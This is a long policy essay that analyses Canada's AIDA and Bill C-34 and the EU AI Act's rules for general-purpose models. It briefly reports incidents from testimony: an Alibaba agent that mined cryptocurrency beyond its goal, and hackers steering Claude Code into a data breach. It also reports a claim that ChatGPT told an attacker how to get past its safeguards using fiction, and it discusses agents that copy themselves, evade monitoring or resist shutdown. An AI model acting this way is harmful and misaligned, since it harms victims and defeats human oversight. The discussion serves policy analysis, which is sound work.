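Hadfield's deeper objection was to AIDA's method. Like the EU, it had companies assess whether their product could hurt someone, as product-safety law does. Such assessments don't show what happens to markets and courts when large numbers of autonomous agents buy, sell and run websites. She wanted every regulator to study how AI would affect its ability to do its job.

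She also proposed a registry. Developers of the largest models would tell the government what they had built, how big it was, what capabilities they knew about and what kinds of data they had used for training. The government would keep this confidential. Bengio wanted the registry to start as soon as the law passed and to include safety assessments, which a regulator could later use to set conditions for permits. He suggested starting with the threshold in President Biden's executive order, 10^26 operations, and letting the regulator adjust it. (In the transcript he speaks of operations "per second", but the order counted the total.)

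Nicole Foster of AWS said that a registry would not be effective. She argued that a list of models doesn't show whether a model is suitable for a particular use, and that customers can find that out only by testing the model with their own data. This is a good objection to using a registry as a mark of quality, but Hadfield wanted one because governments did not know which large models existed. Testing by customers doesn't solve that problem. The amended bill didn't solve it either, because the Commissioner could demand assessments only from companies that already offered or ran a system.

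Jennifer Quaid, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, made the related suggestion in December that companies report at regular intervals in a standard form. This would let officials build knowledge gradually and learn to tell which cases need intervention.

Under Bengio's threshold, the hypothetical developer would have to register its large model, which took 3×10^26 FLOP to train, if the law applied to foreign companies. It would not have to register its small open-weight model, which took about a twentieth of the threshold amount of compute. This gives some support to Bailey's point about smaller models, because if the small model turned out to be good at breaking into computers, the registry would have no record of it and anyone could already have downloaded it.

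### Objections that the bill was too broad

The technology companies agreed that Canada should regulate AI, but they wanted the law to focus on particular uses. Foster argued that risk depends on context, so rules work best when they target specific high-risk uses. She said a police officer's autocorrect might be a high-impact system if the officer used it to fill in a traffic ticket. She had a point if the schedule is read literally, at least about software made for the police, because it covered help with law enforcement and set no minimum level of risk. Her other example, a video call for a job interview, is weaker because software that blurs the background on a call takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

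Hadfield agreed with part of this. She said that in health care, the same class could include both an appointment calendar and a tool that diagnoses patients. But she wanted the law to look at how much harm a system could do in any field, while Foster would have started from decisions that affect a person's rights, health or safety. Foster's approach suits a mortgage application well, but it would not obviously cover the hypothetical customer who uses the agent to look for weaknesses in a power company's software. The general-purpose category did cover that use.

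Under AIDA's amended text, a system had to be designed for use in many fields to count as general-purpose, so a route planner would not have qualified. Amanda Craig of Microsoft wrongly claimed that AIDA applied the same rules to a system that plans delivery routes and one that approves mortgages. Rick Perkins, a Conservative member, made the same mistake about a seafood company in his constituency that was training AI to tell scallops from surf clams. He thought the software would become general-purpose if the company sold it to others, and Craig replied that this was exactly her point. However, the software would have had no general-purpose duties regardless of how many companies bought it.

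The companies had a stronger argument when they complained, as Sookman did, that the general-purpose category had no tiers. A restaurant chain that used a general assistant to manage its stock might have had some of a deployer's duties, and the text did not make them lighter than those of a company using the same assistant for something dangerous.

The companies also disputed the cost. Foster said that some risk assessments cost millions of dollars, whereas the European Commission had estimated a few thousand euros for an average high-risk system under its own proposal. The two figures probably describe very different systems, and the committee had no independent estimate for AIDA. Curran admitted that all four companies present could afford to comply, but she expected the bill to hurt Canadian AI companies. Bailey feared that strict rules would benefit large companies because smaller competitors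 couldn't meet them. But Nicole Janssen, who ran the Canadian company AltaML, called the bill necessary and "a solid step in the right direction".

Business groups also objected in writing. In *Recommendation for further AIDA consultations with industry to refine the legislation* (2024), the Canadian Chamber of Commerce asked the committee for more consultation and for rules compatible with those of other countries. A brief of 1 March 2024, in Canada Commons' *Standing Committee on Industry and Technology* (2024), criticised the word "services" in the schedule. Sookman and Bailey made the same objection, and Bailey told members that practically everything technology offers is some sort of service. The schedule covered only decisions about access to services and their price, but this still included much ordinary commerce.

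Gagné objected to a single law for all AI. He compared AI to energy, where countries regulate oil, gas and electricity separately, and recommended "surgical" rules for each industry. He had advised the European Commission on AI and thought the EU had tried to cover too much. Quaid replied that a general law does not prevent anyone from adding rules for cars or hospitals. She seems to have the better argument on frontier systems, because a model that anyone can use for almost anything doesn't belong to any single industry, and each industry's regulator could reasonably leave it to the others.

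### Which forecasts came true

The case for covering advanced AI rested partly on forecasts. As of late 2026, those forecasts have a mixed record, though the witnesses who expected rapid progress have been more accurate so far.

| Witness | Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harris, December 2023 | AI able to carry out catastrophic malware attacks within a few years | Largely borne out as a forecast of ability |
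| Harris, December 2023 | AIDA in force in 2026 | Wrong: the bill lapsed in January 2025 |
| Hadfield, January 2024 | Autonomous AI agents active in the economy within two to five years | Borne out for agents that operate other software; effects on whole markets less clear |
| Tessari L'Allié, January 2024 | Human-level AI in as little as two to five years, with a 5% to 10% chance in 2024 | It did not arrive in 2024, as he thought likely; the longer period ends in January 2029 |
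| Bailey, January 2024 | World-ending risk perhaps 20 or 30 years away | Too early to judge |
| Bengio, February 2024 | A serious threat from AI-assisted cyberattacks perhaps a year or two after the threat from disinformation | Borne out, with roughly the right timing |

The best evidence on Harris and Bengio's warnings about cyberattacks is Anthropic's Mythos model. Mythos found software flaws, which is the ability they had warned about, though finding flaws is not the same as attacking a country. Anthropic thought this ability serious enough to restrict the model's release in April 2026. Mythos is not evidence on Harris's other warning, about biological weapons. His forecast that developers would scale up frontier systems hundreds or thousands of times is hard to check because developers often don't publish how much compute they use.

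Bengio gave both a date and a reason for his forecast. He expected programming to improve faster than any other ability because developers can generate unlimited practice material for it, as they had for the board game Go. Epoch AI later provided evidence that programming is among the fields where progress has most clearly accelerated, which suggests that his forecast was more than a lucky guess about timing.

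Bailey told members that there was no legal vacuum and that Canada had time to get the law right. He was speaking mainly of risks to the whole world, and nobody can yet show that his estimate of 20 or 30 years was wrong. But a legislator who took his testimony as a reason to wait would have been unprepared for Mythos, which arrived a little over two years later.

### Whether to pass an imperfect law

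Bengio argued that an imperfect law that regulators could adapt was better than no law. The regulations would take about two years, so he wanted some duties, including the registry, to apply from the day the bill passed. Voluntary codes could help in the meantime, but he said they favoured the companies that ignored them. He also advised against putting much detail into the Act, because the technology and the ways people misuse it would change.

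Hadfield agreed about the urgency and disliked the amendments because they moved requirements from regulations into the Act. Curran also preferred the original 2022 text, which she called "quite good and quite workable", because it would have let Canada wait for international agreement before settling the details. Their reasons were nearly opposite, since Hadfield supported rules for large models and Curran's company sells them. But the original text left the requirements to later regulations, so each could hope for rules they liked.

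To reduce the uncertainty before regulations arrived, Hadfield suggested temporary guidelines that would protect any company that followed them, and private regulators licensed by the government. Bailey objected that official certification of OpenAI's safety tools would help OpenAI and make it harder for smaller companies to enter the market.

The case for starting again was also strong. Perkins pointed out that Parliament usually takes five to ten years to return to a law, so members should not count on correcting one soon. He thought the bill lacked basic principles and gave the department a "blank cheque". Ifill complained that the government had held no public consultation before introducing it, and representatives of AWS, Google, Meta and Microsoft said nobody had consulted their companies at that stage. According to Bailey, AI businesses made up only 5% of the committee's witnesses.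 A business submission on Canada Commons complained that few hearings followed the amendments.

Several members said witnesses had asked them to defeat the bill or split it up. In a hearing recorded by openparliament.ca, one witness thought that separating AIDA from the privacy law would help, and that if AIDA passed anyway, it should include a regular review. This would have met part of Perkins's objection. Tessari L'Allié also supported a review.

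Many witnesses on both sides of this argument wanted a more independent Commissioner than the amended text provided. Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal, said that a department which funds AI should not also police it, and Bengio and Cofone agreed. But Hadfield warned that a body responsible only for preventing harm might give too little weight to the benefits of AI. Tessari L'Allié proposed leaving the regulator in the department, with dozens or even hundreds of staff, and having an independent parliamentary office oversee it.

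If Parliament had passed the bill in the spring of 2024 and the regulations had taken two years, most of the detailed duties would have begun at about the time Anthropic restricted Mythos. So without the immediate duties that Bengio wanted, even a quick vote would barely have been in time. In fact, the bill had been dead for more than a year when Anthropic restricted Mythos, and some of the same witnesses testified to Parliament again in 2026.

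## Checking a product definition: Canada's chatbot bill and the government's defence

Wyatt Tessari L'Allié returned to the House of Commons industry committee on 9 March 2026. The proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) had lapsed more than a year earlier, and nothing had replaced it. According to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2026), he told members that earlier AI could only talk, whereas the new agents could act. On 10 June, the government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, whose main AI provisions apply only to systems that talk.

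Bill C-34 regulates a type of product, chatbots that the public in Canada can use, whereas AIDA's schedule classified systems by what people used them for. Most of the bill concerns social media, including a minimum age of 16 for accounts. It would also create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission. The minister in charge is Marc Miller, who is responsible for culture, rather than the AI minister, Evan Solomon.

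### The five parts of the definition

Under the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a "chatbot service" is an AI system that meets all five of these conditions:

1. it communicates over the Internet;
2. people can use it through a website or application that is "publicly accessible in Canada";
3. it has a natural language interface and gives "adaptive, human-like responses" in the form of a conversation;
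4. a user could, over several interactions or sessions, use it to simulate a lasting human-like relationship, such as a friendship, an intimate relationship or therapy;
5. its developer or operator has not fully determined its answers in advance.

The fourth condition is the hardest to apply. The law firm Osler points out that it depends on what a system can do, not on what its developer designed or advertised it to do. A fitness coach or language tutor that remembers its users might qualify. A general assistant sold for coding might also qualify if a user can get it to behave like a therapist. Laws in New York and Oregon are narrower because they apply to systems designed to simulate such relationships.

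Under this wording, a developer can't avoid the definition by leaving the purpose out of its documentation, which closes one gap that worried critics of use-based laws. Cabinet could exempt systems that "exclusively" serve a purpose named in regulations, but a general-purpose assistant would be unlikely to qualify.

The bill therefore uses a capability to determine which systems it covers, as several of AIDA's critics had wanted, but that capability is companionship. Osler asks whether a system could fall outside the definition if its terms of service forbid companion uses or technical safeguards make them difficult. The bill doesn't address this. If safeguards are enough, a developer could avoid all of the bill's duties by training its assistant to be impersonal and not to remember users, even if the assistant was very good at breaking into computers.

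### The hypothetical case

The five conditions treat the versions of the hypothetical model very differently.

| Version | Is it a chatbot service? | Conditions that decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Public assistant | Very probably | It meets all five, with some doubt about the fourth |
| Agent without a conversational interface | No | It fails the third and probably the fourth |
| Service sold only to businesses | Probably not | It probably fails the second |
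| Internal model | No | It fails the second |
| Downloadable small model | Not as a bare file | It fails the first and third |

Many AI agents take instructions through a chat window, and one that does may well meet the bill's definition. But the bill would then regulate the conversation and not most of the agent's work. For example, the duty on harmful content concerns what a service communicates "to a user", so it would not cover threatening emails that a user has the agent send to a neighbour, who is not a user of the service.

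Osler expects a paid service, or one that requires registration, to count as publicly accessible if the company generally offers it to the public. An assistant that only an organisation's own staff can use probably would not count. A service that the developer sells to selected companies under contract falls between the two, though it seems closer to the staff-only assistant.

Oddly, a model may fail the second condition because its developer thought it too dangerous for the public and restricted its release. Anthropic, for example, restricted the release of Mythos because of what it could do to other people's software.

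The bill would impose no obligations during the three months when only the developer's staff use the model, even if the developer moved the work to Canada. Global News' *Ottawa ‘not responsible’ for regulating AI data centre power use* reports that Anthropic has signed a 20-year lease on a data centre in Nova Scotia, which should open late in 2027. If the hypothetical developer ran its internal model in such a building, the model would still not be publicly accessible.

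A downloadable model may sit on a public website, but it has no interface and can run offline on a laptop. If someone turns it into a companion app, that person operates the app and may have duties under the bill, while the original developer has none. This is a sensible way to deal with a bad companion app, but it gives nobody a reason to test the model before thousands of people have copied it.

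### When a chatbot becomes a regulated chatbot

A service that meets the definition has almost no duties until it becomes a "regulated chatbot service", which happens when its number of users reaches a figure that cabinet sets by regulation. Cabinet can also designate a smaller service if it is satisfied that the service "poses a significant risk of harm to individuals in Canada".

As in the 2022 version of AIDA, the trigger depends on regulations that do not exist yet. The uncertainty is smaller this time, since any plausible threshold would include the most popular assistants. But the number of users is a poor measure of capability. A new company's frontier assistant could have few Canadian users, while an old model with a friendly personality could have millions.

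Cabinet could correct for this with its power to designate. It could designate a small chatbot that was unusually good at hacking, for example, because the power isn't limited to harm to children or to harmful content. But designation would only subject that chatbot to the ordinary chatbot duties, and cabinet could not designate an agent that doesn't meet the definition.

The bill is clearer than AIDA about foreign companies. A service qualifies if people in Canada can access it, so the hypothetical developer would have duties for its public assistant even if it had no office or staff there. The duties fall on the "operator", which is the developer when it runs its own assistant. When another company builds a chatbot on the same model, that company is the operator.

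### What operators would have to do

An operator would have to take measures "adequate to mitigate the risk" that its chatbot communicates any of seven kinds of harmful content to a user:

- intimate images shared without consent, including realistic fakes;
- material that sexually exploits children or harms survivors of such abuse again;
- encouragement of self-harm, eating disorders or suicide that could lead a child to act on it;
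- bullying of children;
- hateful material that is likely to stir up hatred in others;
- incitement to violence, including threats;
- material that promotes or assists terrorism or violent extremism.

For social media, the bill lists factors for judging whether measures are adequate, such as their effectiveness and the company's size. It has no such list for chatbots, although the Commission could require particular measures by regulation.

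The operator would also have to reduce the risk that the chatbot deceives people about being an AI, poses as a doctor or another licensed professional and gives advice people may rely on, manipulates users into an attachment that may cut them off from other people or reality, or encourages suicide or deadly acts. The Commission could add other behaviours to this list.

The crisis duty is more specific. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and then direct the user to a suitable crisis service where a human is available at that moment. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes the duty as almost certainly a response to the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026.

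CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) describes a later report on that case by the magazine Mother Jones. ChatGPT had allegedly told the attacker, who killed eight people, how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and how to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. A user who follows that advice may never "express" an intention, in which case the crisis duty wouldn't apply. The duties on violent content and on encouraging deadly acts might still apply, but an operator could argue that describing a weapon is not the same as encouraging its use.

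The bill does not require operators to call the police either. The Commission would write guidelines on when operators should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, and a review within three years would have to recommend whether to make notification compulsory.

Finally, the operator would submit a digital safety plan to the Commission and publish a version of it. The plan would have to assess the risks of harmful content and behaviour, describe the safeguards and how well they work, and report how many complaints users had made. According to DLA Piper, breaking the rules could cost a company up to C$10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever is greater, with fines of up to C$20 million or 5% for the most serious offences.

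Children of any age could still use chatbots. Miller's reason is that chatbots can do children great damage but can also help with their education (Karadeglija and Lee, 2026, *Ottawa Moves to Bar Kids Under 16 from Social Media, Regulate Chatbots*).

### Cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control

None of these duties mentions cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. The first two partly fall under terrorism content, which includes providing "training, skills or expertise" for an act of terrorism or violent extremism. An assistant that taught a member of an extremist group to grow a pathogen would be communicating harmful content, so its operator would need safeguards against this. The operator would probably have its chatbot refuse such requests from everyone, since operators can rarely check who is asking.

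The bill counts an act as terrorism or violent extremism only if somebody commits it for a political, religious or ideological purpose and intends to intimidate the public or put pressure on a person, government or organisation. Poisoning a former employer out of spite wouldn't qualify. The category for inciting violence may not cover the chatbot's answer either, because it requires content that actively encourages or threatens an attack, and a chatbot can give information about a poison without encouraging anybody to use it. If the user admits the plan, the chatbot must refer them to a crisis service.

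The gap is wider for cyberattacks. Most criminals who break into computers want money or data. To count as terrorism, an attack must also involve violence or property damage and be able to endanger lives or public safety. Stealing millions of tax records would meet neither condition. The definition also excludes the official activities of a state's armed forces, so teaching a foreign military hacker to shut down a Canadian power grid might not count.

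If a customer used the hypothetical agent to look for weaknesses in a power company's software, the agent's developer would therefore probably face no legal difficulty under C-34, even if the agent had a chat window. The amended text of AIDA, the earlier bill that died, would have required the developer to consider that use before release.

The bill barely addresses loss of control. A chatbot may not pretend to be human, but none of the listed duties covers a system that copies itself, avoids monitoring or resists shutdown. The Commission could try to add these to the list of harmful behaviours, which seems legally possible because one of the bill's purposes is to reduce the risk of harm to chatbot users "and other persons". But the new rule would apply only to regulated chatbots, and self-replication is more worrying in an agent with access to servers.

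One useful provision in the rules on safety plans would require an operator to report the topics of its research into content, behaviour or design features that pose "a risk of significant psychological or physical harm", even outside the listed categories, and summarise what it found. If the developer had tested whether its assistant could help someone make a biological weapon, the Commission would apparently be entitled to a summary. The public might not see it, because the published plan can leave out trade secrets and confidential technical information.

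This is the closest C-34 comes to a transparency rule for frontier systems, but it doesn't require anyone to do the research, so a developer that never tests for biological misuse has nothing to report. The rule also applies to a service that is already regulated, so the summary could arrive long after the developer finished the model.

### The bill in Parliament

The House of Commons heritage committee is studying the bill, and its hearings this autumn have dealt mostly with children and free speech. CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026) reports that Charlotte Moore Hepburn, a paediatrician at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, told members on 19 November that chatbots had given detailed advice on taking large numbers of pills. She supported the bill because it combines age limits, a strong regulator and design rules.

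Miller appeared on 1 December. Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says* reports that he was open to "reasonable" amendments, and Collins (2026), in *Miller considering amending C-34 to include video game platforms*, describes one he suggested himself. The media policy blogger howardalaw (2026), in *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, wrote on 5 December that the committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year. The Liberals have a majority, so opposition amendments will pass only if the minister wants them.

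Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary has proposed delaying the age limit until the Commission can review safety plans, and requiring those plans to deal with addictive design, recommendation algorithms, content moderation and interactive safeguards. Conservatives want a narrower definition of hatred, closer to the one in criminal law. None of these proposals would extend the bill to agents or internal models.

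After the committee, the bill has to pass the House and the Senate. Global News' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* reports that setting up the regulator should take about 18 months once the bill becomes law. If Parliament passed the bill in spring 2027, the regulator would be ready in late 2028. DLA Piper warns that some provisions could take years to come into force, because cabinet decides when each one starts.

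When the bill appeared, Tessari L'Allié called it "an important first step", provided the regulations were good. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, wanted it to go further on chatbots that agree with whatever users tell them, which can be dangerous for people with delusions. Both seem right about the bill as a chatbot law, which is how the government presented it. Canadian Heritage wrote in its announcement, *Government of Canada introduces legislation* (2026), that the bill would cover "certain AI chatbot services" and make them address harm before it happens.

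### The government's case that other laws fill the gaps

The government does not rely on C-34 alone. Solomon gave his fullest recent defence at a press conference in Vancouver on 10 November, when a reporter asked whether Canada had enough safeguards. He objected to the claim that AI was unregulated, giving the example that a company can't simply release a medical device that uses AI because "it still has to be approved" (Jäger, 2026, *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’*).

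This is true, and it is a good argument against a second set of rules for medical devices. AIDA's amendments excluded those devices for the same reason. But an approval system works when a product has a stated purpose that a regulator can examine. No Canadian regulator requires approval for a general assistant just because some users will ask it about chest pains, or for an agent just because one customer will use it on a power company's systems.

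Solomon distinguished these products from frontier systems. He called frontier developments "a real concern" and described the alignment problem as one where a system "goes rogue" and does something people didn't expect. The rest of his answer addressed that concern, though some parts were more relevant to it than others.

Solomon said he had tabled privacy legislation that would let people have their data deleted, get AI deepfakes taken down and stop "surveillance pricing", in which a company uses what it knows about a customer to set that customer's price. The right to deletion could matter to a frontier developer whose training data includes personal information, but the Italian ChatGPT case showed that removing data from a trained model is much harder than removing it from a database. None of the three rights addresses what a model can do to a computer network, and a developer could respect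 all of them while building a very dangerous model.

He had promised a new privacy law months earlier. In the Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence* (2026), from 5 February, he described a national strategy with three pillars, "build, empower and protect", and placed privacy and child safety under the third. He also argued that "sovereignty is a form of safety", meaning that Canada is safer with its own data centres and AI companies. Canadian ownership can help keep data under Canadian law, but it would not make a model with dangerous abilities any safer.

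After the reports about ChatGPT and Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies could be held to account. Federal justice minister Sean Fraser's office replied that criminal law was already "technology-neutral" and applied equally to tech and other companies. It also pointed to Bill C-34.

Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, agrees that the Code needs no change. In the Canadian Press report that CityNews published, he argued that C-34 would make such cases easier to bring by giving AI companies legal duties. His argument is probably strongest for criminal negligence, which in Canada can mean recklessly failing to do something the law requires. If an operator ignored its duty to reduce the risk of violent content and somebody died, a prosecutor could cite that duty.

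The same argument shows where criminal law is weak. C-34 creates no duties for an internal model or a business-only agent, so it would give prosecutors nothing to cite. Prosecutors also normally act after the harm is done. A technology-neutral law can punish a person who uses an agent to attack a hospital, and perhaps a company that knowingly helped, but it doesn't require anyone to test the agent first. When a system does something nobody intended, prosecutors may struggle to find anyone with a guilty mind.

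Prime Minister Mark Carney said on 29 September that Parliament would address AI safety during the current session. It was not clear whether he meant C-34 or a separate bill.

### The regulator and the Canadian AI Safety Institute

Solomon has also promised a digital regulator that will "have teeth to hold big tech accountable". He used similar language in September, as Nichols reported in *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”* (2026). The Digital Safety Commission would have strong powers where C-34 applies. It could hold hearings, send inspectors, order a company to change its conduct and impose large penalties. It could also give approved researchers access to company data, and company employees could complain to it confidentially.

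But these powers were designed for the bill's own duties. For a chatbot not yet regulated, the Commission could demand information only to work out how many users it has. An employee who believed an internal model was evading monitoring could hardly use the complaints procedure, because it covers only regulated services.

Canada studies advanced AI through the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the government launched in 2024. Solomon says the institute's work includes testing and evaluating models and examining how developers release them and report incidents. The government has given it another C$50 million, and Canada is working with the United Kingdom on alignment. This work is much closer to the concerns about frontier systems than anything in C-34.

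The weakness is that the bill doesn't connect the institute to the regulator. The Commission would have to consult the broadcasting regulator, the Privacy Commissioner and the federal police, but not the institute. It could make agreements with other federal bodies if the minister approved, so the institute might still test regulated chatbots for it. For any other model, the institute would still depend on the developer's cooperation under C-34.

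Recent events have made this more pressing. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reports that the government suffered an AI-enabled attack shortly before 3 December. It affected at least 4,600 people and organisations and some 125,000 documents in an online export control system. Solomon said attackers were using AI to find existing weaknesses, which had increased the pace and scope of attacks. He announced C$2 million for the institute to study cyber defence. This may help defenders, but C-34 does not cover the use of AI he described.

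### Agents, loss of control and the limits of national law

In March, Tessari L'Allié had testified to the industry committee about systems like these. He said that hackers had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into breaking into Mexican government systems and stealing data on more than 100 million people, and that the agent had planned and carried out most of the campaign. He also described an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that had set up a way to mine cryptocurrency, although its engineers had given it an unrelated goal.

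The two incidents raise different problems. In the Mexican case, the hackers intended the result, so better safeguards against misuse might have stopped them. In the Alibaba case, by his account, no user asked for the harmful behaviour. When the Conservative member Raquel Dancho suggested that the new systems simply made hackers more competent, he agreed but said that loss of control was an additional risk. An agent that could pay for its own computing and copy itself would be more like a disease in a network than a tool.

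He wanted Parliament to ban capabilities that pose an unacceptable risk, starting with an immediate moratorium on the latest agents. He also wanted the government to work with AI companies, data centres and internet providers to find out which agents were running in Canada, and to prepare ways to shut down dangerous ones.

A moratorium in Canada alone would have been hard to justify, because it would have taken useful tools away from Canadian companies while attackers of Canadian systems could have kept using agents elsewhere. His monitoring proposal is easier to defend. Canada would benefit from knowing which agents run on its networks even if no other country did the same, and C-34 would not provide that information because most of those agents are not public chatbots.

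David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, agreed with him about security and loss of control. Duvenaud had led a team at Anthropic that tested whether the company's AI could pursue hidden agendas, and he belongs to a group that advises the federal government on safe AI, although he was speaking for himself. He spent most of his time on a different danger. He expected AI to match or outperform people in almost all important office and decision-making jobs within about five to ten years. Workers would then lose bargaining power, and governments would have less reason to respond to citizens whose labour they no longer needed.

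His forecast is uncertain, as he told members who pressed him on dates. But if he is right, neither a list of uses nor a definition of a chatbot would help much, because the harm would come from millions of ordinary business decisions and each product involved could comply with the law. Gillian Hadfield had similarly criticised AIDA for assessing one product at a time.

The government has heard conflicting advice on how far to go. Solomon told the ethics committee that a task force of 28 experts had reported on subjects from safety to adoption, and that more than 11,000 people had responded to a public consultation. Luc Thériault, a Bloc Québécois member, read out a protest by 160 academics, lawyers and organisations, who said the process favoured business interests and the task force had no human rights representatives. Solomon answered that the consultation had been open and that the government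 was still meeting people.

Canada is also funding people who disagree about frontier AI. CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026) reports that Canada and Germany will invest up to C$300 million in LawZero, the non-profit where Yoshua Bengio is trying to build safer AI. Solomon announced the investment in September at a conference where he shared a panel with Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere. A Conservative member had told the ethics committee that Ottawa gave Cohere C$240 million for computing. Gomez called numerical estimates of extinction risk misleading and warned against letting a few Silicon Valley companies write the rules. Asked whether AI posed an existential risk, Solomon said only that the government took all the risks seriously.

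The government and its critics agree that Canada can't manage frontier AI alone. Tessari L'Allié wanted Canada to lead talks on a treaty, and Duvenaud said no country could do much by itself to slow the replacement of human workers. Solomon and Carney have proposed a Technology Stability Board through which countries would cooperate on testing models, reporting incidents and deciding about releases. On 3 December Solomon called the board urgent, but he did not say whether other governments had agreed to create it.

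The proposed technology board is modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations. Those recommendations matter because national regulators can already impose rules on banks. A technology board could likewise recommend that governments test frontier models before release, and the Canadian AI Safety Institute could run the tests. But C-34 would not let the federal government make a developer hand over an unreleased model.

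## Adding rules for models to a law about uses: the EU AI Act and bills that follow it

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had much the same gaps as the simplest use-based law. Legislators kept the proposal's banned and high-risk uses but added a separate chapter on general-purpose models, so the Commission can now ask the developer of a frontier model how it tests for dangerous abilities, even if nobody puts the model to a banned or high-risk use.

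### How the model chapter got into the Act

The Council's draft of November 2021 exempted general-purpose systems. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary on the Act, links the later move away from this exemption to the rapid spread of generative AI. In December 2022, a week after ChatGPT appeared, EU governments agreed on a new draft. It would have applied some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that people might use in high-risk ways, once the Commission had worked out the details. In June 2023 the European Parliament went further and proposed duties for the developers of "foundation models", regardless of how people used them.

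France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for models. In a joint paper in November 2023, they argued that the risk lies in how people apply a model, so the Act should regulate applications and not the underlying technology. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct and publish model cards, with no penalties at first. They also worried about European companies such as France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha, which were young and trying to catch up with much larger American competitors. Binding rules might have taken time and money that those competitors could more easily spare.

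Supporters of binding rules replied that without them, the duties would fall on whoever built a product with the model, often a small company that could not know how the developer had trained it. The European Commission still gives this as a reason for the chapter, saying that developers have to understand their models well enough for the companies that build on them to meet their own obligations. Canada's amended bill had this problem.

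The French and German argument is fairly convincing for recruitment or lending, where the danger comes from the application. It is much weaker for an ability like Mythos's, which was dangerous before anybody built an application with it. The worry about small companies was a good reason to limit the strictest duties to a few developers, and negotiators did so.

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. Providers of all general-purpose models would have basic duties, providers of the most capable models would have more, and a code of practice would supply the details. President Macron complained afterwards that Europe was regulating things it might never produce, but France joined the other governments in approving the text in February 2024. One late draft, preserved in Algolia's *Article 52b*, still has the model rules in an inserted "Title VIIIA", between parts of the law that had been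 written without them.

### Which models count, and what every developer must do

Springlex's *Article 51 Classification of general-purpose AI models* reproduces the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other systems. The definition applies however the developer markets the model, so a developer cannot avoid it by not naming a purpose.

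"Significant generality" is vague, so the Commission adopted guidelines on 18 July 2025, as DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reports. As a rule of thumb, a model probably qualifies if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. A model that can only play chess would not qualify, however much compute it took. The malware model that Jérémie Harris described to Canadian members of Parliament would not qualify either, if it could do nothing else.

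Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the developer of any general-purpose model has to:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give this to the authorities on request;
- give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

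A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties, unless the model has systemic risk. None of the four duties requires the model to be safe, so a developer could meet them all with a model that was good at designing pathogens.

### Systemic risk and the 10^25 presumption

The Act's safety duties apply only to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and significantly affects the EU market, through the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This is much broader than AIDA's definition of harm.

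One of the two ways a model can enter this category is to have "high-impact capabilities", which artificialintelligenceact.eu defines as abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. In *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), its answers to common questions, the Commission put the cost of such training at tens of millions of euros and said that only a handful of companies developed models with systemic risk. The Commission must update the threshold when changes in technology make this necessary.

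The other way into the category is designation by the Commission. It can designate a model, with or without an alert from its panel of independent scientists, if the model's abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. An annex lists the criteria, which include the model's size, benchmark results and number of users. This power is broader than the Canadian cabinet's power to designate a chatbot under Bill C-34, because it covers models without a chat window or public website.

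The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the test for high-impact capabilities, or after it becomes clear that the model will. The developer can argue in the notification that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. If the Commission finds that the argument is not well enough supported, the model stays classified as having systemic risk. The developer of a designated model can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months, but must give new reasons.

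If a model exceeds the threshold, its developer has the burden of proving that the Commission should not apply the strictest rules. The developer of an older model might well succeed, because a model trained in 2023 with slightly more than 10^25 FLOP is far behind the frontier in late 2026. Until then, the law still presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities.

The developer of a model with systemic risk has four further duties. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* quotes two of them, which are to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing (trying to make the model misbehave), and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The other two are to report serious incidents and to protect the model against theft and intrusion. RAND's *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI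 Models with Systemic Risk* suggests that the United States could copy the EU's rules on incidents and cybersecurity.

### The Code of Practice

These duties are short and general. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all developers of general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. The safety chapter names four risks that these developers must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Neither AIDA nor C-34 has anything comparable.

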